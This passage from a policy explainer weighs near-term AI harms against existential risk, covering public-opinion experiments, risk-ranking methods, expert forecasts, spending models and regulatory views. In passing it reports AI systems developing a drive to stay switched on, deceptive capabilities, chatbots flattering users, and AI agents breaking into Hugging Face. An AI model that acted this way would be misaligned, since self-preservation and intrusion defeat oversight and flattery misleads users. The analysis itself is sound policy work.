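| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their worry about immediate harms. In Study 1, that worry slightly increased. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

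One result favors the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower, and the adjusted P value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the effect, so the Study 2 result was probably due to chance. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

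The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments don't settle whether the two kinds of risk compete for attention, because participants could give both the highest rating. A legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The experiments also didn't withhold news of other harms from the people who read about extinction, whereas a newspaper may run the extinction story in place of one about hiring software, so its readers never see the second story. Hoes and Gilardi did measure some outcomes closer to politics, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the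 effects in their main text concern only the ratings.

There is also some evidence that the risk of extinction draws less public attention than nearer harms do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, people campaigning to prevent an AI catastrophe have a practical reason to talk more about near-term harms.

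### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Evidence about institutions is limited. Most of it consists of totals, which show how much attention each risk received but not how much it would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The best data on newsrooms come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination, and only 7.24% covered existential risks. The sorting was rough and placed instructions for biological weapons under "content safety", so the share of articles covering catastrophic risk as a whole was probably somewhat higher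 than 7%.

A subject with such a small share can't have pushed out most coverage of the others, but it could have pushed out some. To find out, someone would have to check whether stories about discrimination became rarer in the weeks when extinction was in the news, such as those after the statement of May 2023. The data end well before the incidents of 2026, which gave reporters much more to write about.

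The evidence on funders is limited to scattered grants. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. These sums suggest that funding for such work did not collapse. But interest in all aspects of AI was rising, and groups working on present harms might have received still more if donors had not heard warnings about extinction.

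The clearest case of crowding out is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That's a sensible reason for the agenda, but it still left ministers less time to discuss discrimination.

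American lawmaking shows little sign of such competition. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by that date in 2025, according to Brennen. Besides the chatbot laws, they included at least six that restrict health insurers' use of AI and several on prices that software adjusts automatically. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* counted at least a dozen states considering bills on the most powerful models and at least a dozen considering bills on automated decisions. Lawsuits and federal pressure, rather than a rival bill about catastrophe, brought down one important law on near-term harms, Colorado's on hiring and other high-stakes decisions.

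California and New York each passed laws on near-term AI harms and laws on catastrophic risks in 2025. This is only mild evidence against a trade-off between the two, because both states have large, full-time legislatures. Competition for floor time would be easier to find in a state whose legislature meets for a few months every two years.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined how 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 covered 24 AI risks. Security, reliability and governance failures got the most coverage. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort and the dangers of many AI agents interacting got little. The dangers of interacting agents should have ranked higher if fear of catastrophe had taken over federal policy, but they were still neglected six months before hundreds of OpenAI's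 agents broke into Hugging Face. In the wider archive that supplied the federal documents, MIT found that privacy and transparency, both near-term concerns, were among the five most covered risks.

These counts are a crude measure of protection. Hung and colleagues included proposals as well as enacted laws, and most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. The archive also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI, so it understates how much law already covers near-term harms. For example, an employer that discriminates through software can break a civil rights law that never mentions AI.

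### Which safeguards serve both aims

A third group of people reject the choice altogether. They argue that the same safeguards, especially audits, incident reports and legal liability, reduce both kinds of risk, so effort spent on one also helps with the other. Some legislators already combine the two. Connecticut's SB 5 put rules on chatbots and youth safety in the same bill as provisions on frontier developers, according to Engine. (Engine says that the law regulates those developers, but Brennen found that Connecticut had enacted only protection for their whistleblowers.)

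Information security serves both aims. A developer that protects its servers keeps thieves away from customers' private conversations and stops a terrorist from stealing the model and stripping out its safeguards. Whistleblower protection can also serve both, if it covers an employee who reports harm to teenagers as well as one who reports a dangerous weapons test.

Audits for the two kinds of risk overlap only partly. New York's Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would require independent audits for discrimination, and the Illinois bill requires them for catastrophic risk. Discrimination auditors compare how software treats different groups of applicants, while catastrophic-risk auditors try to find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. They need different skills and inspect different companies, but they share some problems, such as how to stay independent of the clients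 who pay them and how much access to demand. Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent organizations could verify AI systems against agreed standards. Such an organization could settle these questions once for both kinds of auditor.

An incident-reporting office that collects only events that could have led to mass deaths will never learn about a chatbot that encouraged one user's delusions. A lower reporting threshold would catch both kinds of incident, and small failures are often the only early evidence of a larger one.

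Liability works best for near-term harm. A court can order OpenAI to compensate a bereaved family, which gives the company a reason to test its models' behavior more carefully. Those tests may also expose faults that would matter in a more capable model. Liability works less well for catastrophic risks, because the damages could exceed what the company is able to pay, and if humanity went extinct there would be nobody left to sue.

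Other safeguards address only one kind of risk. Checking whether an employer's software rejects women more often than men doesn't help prevent a plague, nor does testing a model's knowledge of pathogens reduce bias in hiring. The federal Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent, doesn't reduce catastrophic risk either. These measures rarely compete for specialists, since few people could do both jobs, but they do compete for money and time on the legislative floor.

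A few safeguards against one kind of risk make the other worse. If a developer lets anyone download a model, outside researchers can check it for bias more easily, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to help with weapons. A company that scans conversations for people planning an attack also reads everyone else's. In such cases, people who hold the third position still have to choose which risk to reduce.

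### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that near-term harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, which is a deeper reason not to choose between the two kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligent AI takes over, a decisive risk because a single abrupt event ends humanity or ruins its prospects. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

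The argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A local fault can spread through the connections and grow. When one power station fails, the others take on its load, and some of them may then fail too. A system can absorb many such shocks while becoming less able to absorb more.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made it hard to agree on facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

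Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 went from one region to a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but does not estimate its probability and proposes computer simulations to substantiate it.

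The story also relies on a trigger, the blackout, that would be a catastrophe by itself. People focused on catastrophic risk want to test powerful models for their ability to attack infrastructure, which might prevent the blackout. Better defenses against fabricated news would help society get through it. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends two systems of oversight. One would control the most advanced AI centrally, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. The other would be a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Both would need staff and money, so a government that adopted them would have more work without gaining the resources to do it.

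Kasirzadeh's argument helps a government choose among near-term harms, since she accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. A legislator who found it convincing would start with harms that make a society worse at handling a shock, such as insecure power grids and fake news reports that people cannot tell from real ones. Biased hiring software would be a lower priority, and the case for regulating it would still rest mainly on its effect on applicants.

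## Ways to order a documented harm against an uncertain catastrophe

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a government has $100 million to spend on one of two AI problems. Harm A is bad medical advice from chatbots, which kills 1,000 people a year. Catastrophe B is a plague designed with a model's help, which would kill 50 million people but has never happened and perhaps never will. Officials facing real choices like this have four common methods: they can compare expected losses, compare how much harm the money would prevent, guard against the worst outcome, or place both risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. These methods can rank the same two risks differently.

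An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Harm A happens every year, so its expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance of the plague in a given year is 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, its expected loss is also 1,000 deaths a year, and at any higher probability the plague ranks first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an international risk management standard, ISO 31000, that advises organizations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

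The result is only as accurate as the probability estimate. If one adviser puts the plague at 0.0002% a year and another at 0.2%, its expected loss is 100 or 100,000 deaths a year, which makes B either a tenth as bad as A or 100 times as bad. The method also counts 50 million deaths in one year as equal to 1,000 deaths a year for 50,000 years, although a society could adapt to the second and might not recover from the first.

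### What the money would achieve

Now suppose that spending $100 million on harm A would reduce it by 30%, saving 300 lives a year. Spending the same amount on B would reduce the plague's probability by a relative 1%, for example from 0.002% to 0.00198%.

| Annual probability of B | Expected deaths a year from B | Lives saved a year by $100 million on B | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 1,000 | 10 | A |
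| 0.02% | 10,000 | 100 | A |
| 0.06% | 30,000 | 300 | Equal |
| 0.2% | 100,000 | 1,000 | B |

If B's probability is between 0.002% and 0.06%, B is the larger risk, but money does more good against A. The upper figure is 30 times the lower because the same money removes 30 times as large a share of A as of B. If $100 million could cut B's probability by a tenth, B would become the better use of the money above 0.006%. The order therefore depends on how far money can reduce each risk as well as on the risk's size, so officials need to know as much about vaccines and DNA screening as about the odds of a plague.

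Dividing the budget in proportion to expected harm can misallocate most of the money. At 0.02%, B's expected loss is ten times A's, so B would get ten of every eleven dollars, even though each dollar spent on B saves a third as many lives as a dollar spent on A.

Cost per life saved is the better guide for spending, but using it requires knowing what the money achieves. Researchers can count deaths from chatbots' advice before and after a reform, but they can't observe a probability falling from 0.002% to 0.00198%. An agency that funds only measured results will therefore always choose A, even if B is a much better use of the money. The 30% also applies only to the first $100 million. The next $100 million might achieve far less against A, in which case a government with more money should fund some of both.

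### Guarding against the worst outcome

Precaution seems to avoid the problem of unknown odds. Its strictest form is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. People usually expect maximin to favor spending to prevent the catastrophe.

In this example it does the opposite and chooses A, however likely the plague is. Spending the money on B makes the plague less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the worst outcome is still that the plague comes and 50,001,000 people die. If the government spends the money on A, the worst outcome is 50,000,700 deaths. Maximin would favor B only if B made the plague impossible, for example by closing every laboratory that could produce it. It would then recommend closing them at almost any price. But if the laboratories closed, the worst case would be a natural plague with nobody left to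 develop the vaccine.

Economists have a milder version for cases where the odds are unknown. The government sets a range of plausible probabilities, assumes the worst one and picks the action with the best expected result. The choice then depends on the most pessimistic adviser whom the others take seriously. If the range runs up to 0.05%, spending on B saves an expected 250 lives and the government picks A. If one adviser persuades the others to extend the range to 0.1%, spending on B saves an expected 500 and the government picks B.

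### Where the UK puts AI

Government emergency planners often use a grid like the one Sætra and Danaher borrowed from corporate risk managers. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the British one, which has five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The register covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is among the most serious, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.

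Officials assess the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five years, but the chance of a deliberate attack over two, because malicious threats change faster. As a result, the score for Catastrophe B, a plague with an annual probability of 0.06%, would depend on its cause. Its chance would be about 0.3% over five years if it escaped from a laboratory by accident, which falls in the second band, but 0.12% over two years if terrorists released it, which falls in the bottom band. Chances of 1 in 600 and 1 in a million both score in the bottom band, and the top level of impact has no ceiling, so 50 million deaths and human extinction would score the same. Officials also leave some scenarios off the grid, because they plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that excludes highly unlikely extremes.

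Harm A does not belong on the grid because the grid is for acute risks, meaning distinct events such as floods and terrorist attacks that call for an emergency response. Harms that continue year after year are chronic risks, which officials assess by another method. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identified 26 chronic risks.

The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics. That label suits job losses or a gradual dependence on software better than it suits loss of control, since a system that escaped its operators and attacked the power grid would be an acute emergency. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He replied that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review and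 that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July edition kept AI as a chronic risk. Officials must also show how AI worsens acute risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

This arrangement makes sense for emergency planners, who prepare for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or an AI system cuts the power. But a legislator can't use this arrangement to compare loss of control over AI with a pandemic, or to see how spending would affect either risk.

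### What experts think the odds are

The missing probabilities usually come from expert estimates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

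In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked a smaller group about particular risks using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Of the 272 people they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 ratings. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

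The experts' ranking doesn't separate near-term harms from catastrophic risks. False information is among the five risks they rated most severe, and the average scores for those five were almost identical, from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Even with "pragmatic" safeguards, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of becoming catastrophic. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert for their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

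The definition of catastrophe matters a great deal here. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so an event could count as a catastrophe at a hundredth of the size that the death toll suggests.

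*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that catastrophe should come first, is one of the paper's coauthors. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median estimates for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%.

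Spread evenly over the years to 2030, those medians come to about 0.02% a year for slow progress and 0.2% for rapid progress. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 times the toll of catastrophe B. If $100 million still cut the catastrophe's probability by a relative 1%, preventing the catastrophe would be the better purchase at any probability above about 0.004% a year, which both scenarios exceed. If it cut the probability by only a relative 0.1%, the threshold would rise to about 0.04%, so reducing harm A would be the better purchase under slow progress and preventing the catastrophe would be better under rapid progress. Ordering the two therefore requires an estimate of how much the money would reduce the risk, as well as the experts' forecasts.

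The two panels also seem to differ in how worried they are. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of about 15% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

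### Why the experts disagree

Some people's estimates differ by more than definitions can explain. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future.

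That record may not be a reason to trust the skeptics. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the idea using a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both near-term events and long-term risks. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with how dangerous they thought the long-term future was. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control of AI.

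*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind their differing views on P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

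The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining such concepts. That may help, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. About ten of those who replied were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field also belonged to. The replies also predate the incidents of 2026, which bear directly on whether people can control these systems.

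### What the public thinks

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public in 2026 how likely AI was to cause an accident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, they gave it a 35% chance, compared with 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. This estimate covers only likelihood, so the public could still put job losses or fraud first. In Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

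In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, respondents gave nothing up by agreeing and did not have to choose between extinction and another AI risk, so someone could agree and still want the next law to deal with chatbots.

People's estimates of catastrophic risk can also change substantially in one evening, which makes them a weak basis for a budget. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity and then took questions for most of an hour. The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among those who had known little about the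 subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The respondents chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their estimates are no guide to national opinion.

### How much to spend on existential risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to calculate that budget. He starts from the $10 million value of a life, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. He also compares AI with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it.

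In his model, people give up some consumption now to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period. The remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. His main case assumes that δ₀ is 1% over ten years and that money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With a starting risk of 0.5%, the answer is 8.3%. If people also value a future population as large as today's, it is 29.5%.

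Because he doesn't know the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them from ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, the best amount also falls to zero if the risk is ten times smaller or spending is five times less effective. This matches the lesson of A and B.

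The size of Jones's main estimate is hard to reconcile with his starting point. If removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, that comes to $10,000 a year over ten years, or about 12% of output per person. Yet in the model, people pay 15.8% a year to remove only a third of the risk. The cause seems to be that the equations count ten years of spending when they reduce the risk but subtract only one year's lost consumption. If they subtracted all ten years, the best level of spending in the main case would be zero. To justify any spending, Jones would then need a starting risk above 2%, much more effective safeguards or some concern for future generations.

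That problem doesn't affect the broader argument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support spending to reduce catastrophic risk. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that such analysis already implies governments should spend much more than they do. They prefer this approach to arguments from the value of all future generations. Those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so a democratic government cannot use them.

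In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones for tackling an important question without much data, but distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A casino knows the odds of roulette, whereas the odds of an AI catastrophe come largely from surveys. Lashkari lists reasons to doubt those surveys, including overconfidence and the wording of questions. A figure like 8.1% therefore looks more precise than it is. Running ten million simulations gives a precise average across the ranges Jones chose, but doesn't show that those ranges are right.

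Doubt about the odds can justify spending more. Lashkari suggests the milder form of maximin as an alternative. Under this rule, the government would assume the top of Jones's 0% to 2% range, and optimal spending in Jones's model would rise from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. If the government also assumed that safeguards do nothing, optimal spending would be zero.

Lashkari also asks what money spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk would buy. During the pandemic, people reduced their risk by staying at home, and economists could measure the cost. By contrast, most proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risk would also change how AI develops, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from a decision to slow AI down. For comparison, Lashkari puts all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP at the time, and spending to limit climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%.

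Saeri and colleagues' experts estimated that "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards would reduce the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe from 21.5% to about 12%. But nobody told them what those safeguards were or what they would cost, so the estimate can't be turned into lives saved per dollar. Saeri and colleagues propose another expert study to judge which safeguards would work and how easily each risk could be reduced.

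## Three views on what should restrain AI developers

Money spent on safeguards does little good if AI developers drop them as soon as a rival gets ahead. Some people therefore want a law that binds every developer. Others rely on competition and expect a careful company to lead its rivals to adopt its standards. Still others want the government to enforce existing laws against fraud and injury and add few rules specific to AI. Many people combine these views. Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of competing on safety, and he now also asks for binding law. Investors who oppose most AI rules still want some that protect children.

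### Binding common rules

Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most powerful models, in the state Assembly. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he imagines a Company A that spends six months on safety testing and a Company B that spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it tests its next model for only three months. Then both go down to two months, and then to one. Bores wants the law to prevent this by setting a minimum for both.

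He wrote this before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, as Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) reports. The bill he describes covers companies that spend over $100 million to train the most capable models. They must publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, disclose serious safety incidents and hold back any model their own tests show to be unreasonably dangerous. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't comply.

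Bores leaves the contents of the plan to the companies because they know their best practices better than regulators do. That is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem in his example. Company B could publish a plan with three months of testing, follow it exactly and still launch first. It would have to hold back a model only if its own tests found the danger, so testing less would make it less likely to have to do so.

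*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes a stricter system in which an outside body would review every frontier model and developers could not release one that failed. Developers can already submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, but Third Way doesn't consider that "a durable solution". It also thinks CAISI's budget is too small at $15 million, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every four hours in the first half of 2026.

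Bores disputes the objection that rules drive companies away. He says New York imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial firms in 2017, and on any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. This is fair evidence about modest rules, but by his own account those laws mostly formalized what responsible companies already did. A law that delayed a new model by three months would give a developer a much stronger reason to leave.

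Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute expects the first binding rules to address near-term harms. He told Axios that chatbots' risks to children have created a "Bernie to Bannon" coalition, which might pass a law requiring companies to test whether their models push people toward self-harm. Legislators could then extend the testing to other dangers. If he is right, people who mainly fear catastrophe have their own reason to support such a law.

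### Can a country afford to regulate alone?

The strongest reply to Bores applies his own example to countries instead of companies. New York can bind Company A and Company B, but no American law binds a developer in China. If competition makes it too hard for one company to be careful alone, it may do the same to a country.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that regulation can restrain AI developers. The article uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help anyone win it. It would help only if three assumptions were true: the lead it produces lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer than oversight would.

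Abiri challenges the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. AI is software and spreads quickly, so a country would be giving up permanent protection for a temporary lead. However, those figures describe 2024 and early 2025, and a short lead could be worth more now if AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei believes. The United States is also trying to make its lead last. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Rapid spread is also a problem for supporters of regulation, because if a Chinese developer can match an American model within months, an American rule that keeps a dangerous ability off the market delays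 it by only those months.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help innovation, as environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research supporting this argument concerns environmental regulation, and one review Abiri cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. An effect that is small for a carmaker could still matter to an AI developer whose lead is a few months.

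Abiri's case against the third assumption is the strongest, because it holds even if the lead lasts. Without oversight, a country's own models would help its enemies spread disinformation, then enable small groups to make biological weapons, and governments would eventually be tempted to deploy systems that nobody can control. Company B can profit from launching early because most of the damage would fall on other people, but a country would bear much of the damage itself. A plague designed with an American model's help, for example, would kill Americans too. A country can therefore have good reason to regulate alone, if its rules reduce these dangers.

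### A race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how competition could make developers safer. A company can prove that responsible practices are possible, then use "market-like forces" to spread them. He doesn't mean that a company should rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates say they are joining Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

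Hiring is the most promising of these because researchers know about safety work that customers never see, and those who fear a rare disaster can choose an employer on that basis. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and a rival can take a long time to adopt a practice that interests it. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Candidates also have influence only while companies badly need them. In June, Amodei wrote that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies, so these companies may soon worry less about losing an engineer.

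Published methods spread most easily when they take little time or money, or when they make a model more useful. A rival can read about a three-month test for free but still needs three months to run it.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". To influence how carefully its rivals build, Anthropic has to keep improving its own models, which makes those rivals hurry. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record validates the strategy overall. Nobody can check that last claim directly, because it depends on how fast and how carefully other developers would have worked if Anthropic had never existed.

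The main objection is that competition corrects only the faults customers notice. If a chatbot flatters its users or invents facts, they complain, and the developer has a strong reason to fix it quickly. But if a model would help one user in ten million make a pathogen, the other users have nothing to complain about until the attack. They may well complain about a safeguard that makes the model refuse ordinary biology questions, so customers can push a developer to weaken it. A race to the top also has to include every developer, because four careful ones can't prevent a disaster caused by a fifth.

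Amodei no longer relies on competition alone. In June he proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models, and in November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit.

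This gives the race to the top a more modest and more convincing purpose. A company that tries out a rule on itself can show legislators that it is workable, and they can then impose it on companies that would never have copied it.

### Light regulation

The US government has argued for light regulation. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to win the AI race. It calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace 50 different sets of state rules.

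The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, but they could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for what other people do with a model. The framework asks Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm on services that children are likely to use. It asks for the least on catastrophic risk, where it wants only that national security agencies be able to understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers.

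Business Standard reports that in November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" to manage carefully, but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would make his remark a narrower objection to international rules.

Supporters of light regulation argue that rules written early fit the technology badly. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that no legislator thirty years ago foresaw online shopping or the many small businesses that now depend on the internet, and that strict safety rules at that time could have prevented both. He would keep the voluntary agreements under which CAISI tests most frontier companies' models before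 launch. Kevin Frazier, another Cato researcher, warns in the institute's *One Rulebook AI* that the country's hopes for AI will "drown in red tape" if states keep regulating out of fear.

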